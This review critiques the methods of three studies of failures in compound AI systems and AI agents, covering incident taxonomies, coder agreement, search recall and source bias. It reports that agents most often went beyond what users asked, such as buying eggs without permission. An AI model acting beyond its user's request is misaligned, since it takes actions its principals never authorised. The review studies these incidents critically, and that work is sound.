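*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examines 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool and a language model. Ninety-seven came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. The study includes an incident only if its root cause was documented and it affected users or triggered an alert to staff. The sample therefore omits failures that nobody noticed or that nobody could explain.

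They sorted the incidents into five categories according to where the failure began:

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents | 38 | 25.3% |
| Generating text | 31 | 20.7% |
| Using tools | 29 | 19.3% |
| Coordinating the components | 28 | 18.7% |
| Passing data between components | 24 | 16.0% |

Retrieval is the largest category, but its lead may be due to chance. If all five categories were equally common, a random sample of 150 incidents would be at least this uneven almost half the time. The coders reached a high kappa of 0.84, but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it doesn't show how well they would have agreed independently.

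Paul and Nandy also report that failures in which a system kept running but gave wrong results took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The real gap is probably larger, since the longest-lasting of these failures may still be undetected.

Outsiders cannot check the anonymised reports, even when an explanation looks wrong. In one incident from an unnamed system, the paper says an equality check failed because a threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between Python and TypeScript programs. But both languages normally store those two numbers as the same value, so the explanation must contain a misprint or leave something out, and readers cannot find out which.

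Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 public records in AIAAIC and the AIID for failures involving AI agents, checked the candidates against their linked sources and kept 695 incidents. They defined agents broadly enough to include Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot. Their coding is more convincing than Paul and Nandy's because two people independently coded 139 of the incidents before resolving their disagreements. The coders' agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 types of failure.

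They also checked how much their search had missed. In a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had not picked out, 23 (8.2 percent) belonged in the study. If the same share held across all 2,775, the search missed about 228 relevant incidents, or roughly a quarter of those in the two databases.

The most common type, with 261 incidents, was an agent going beyond what its user had asked for. This is 38 percent of the collection, but we can't infer from it how often agents do this or what share of their failures it makes up. Nobody counted the tasks that went well, and journalists are more likely to write about an agent that buys eggs without permission than one that fails to find any. An incident could also belong to several types, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. Wang and colleagues write that their counts describe the public record, not how common each failure is in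 use.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) measured how much the share of records involving actual harm depends on which sources are included. Their registry has 336 records in which an agent based on generative AI took the action in question, and 24 percent of these involved actual harm. Most of the rest were weaknesses that researchers had demonstrated before anyone was hurt. One security website supplied 75 of the records, none of which involved actual harm. Excluding that website raises the share to 31 percent, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent.

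The registry also shows a link between agents' independence and harm, but most of it disappears when the sources of the records are balanced. Actual harm occurred in 54 percent of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8 percent of those about assistants. Many of the records about assistants came from researchers looking for weaknesses, while those about autonomous systems more often came from real accidents and attacks. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in their full registry of 487 records the same mix of sources, the shares were 45 percent for fully autonomous systems and 42 percent for assistants. Some of the subgroups used in this adjustment contain only one or two records, so it can't rule out a real difference. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, and a large difference would probably have been better for its business.
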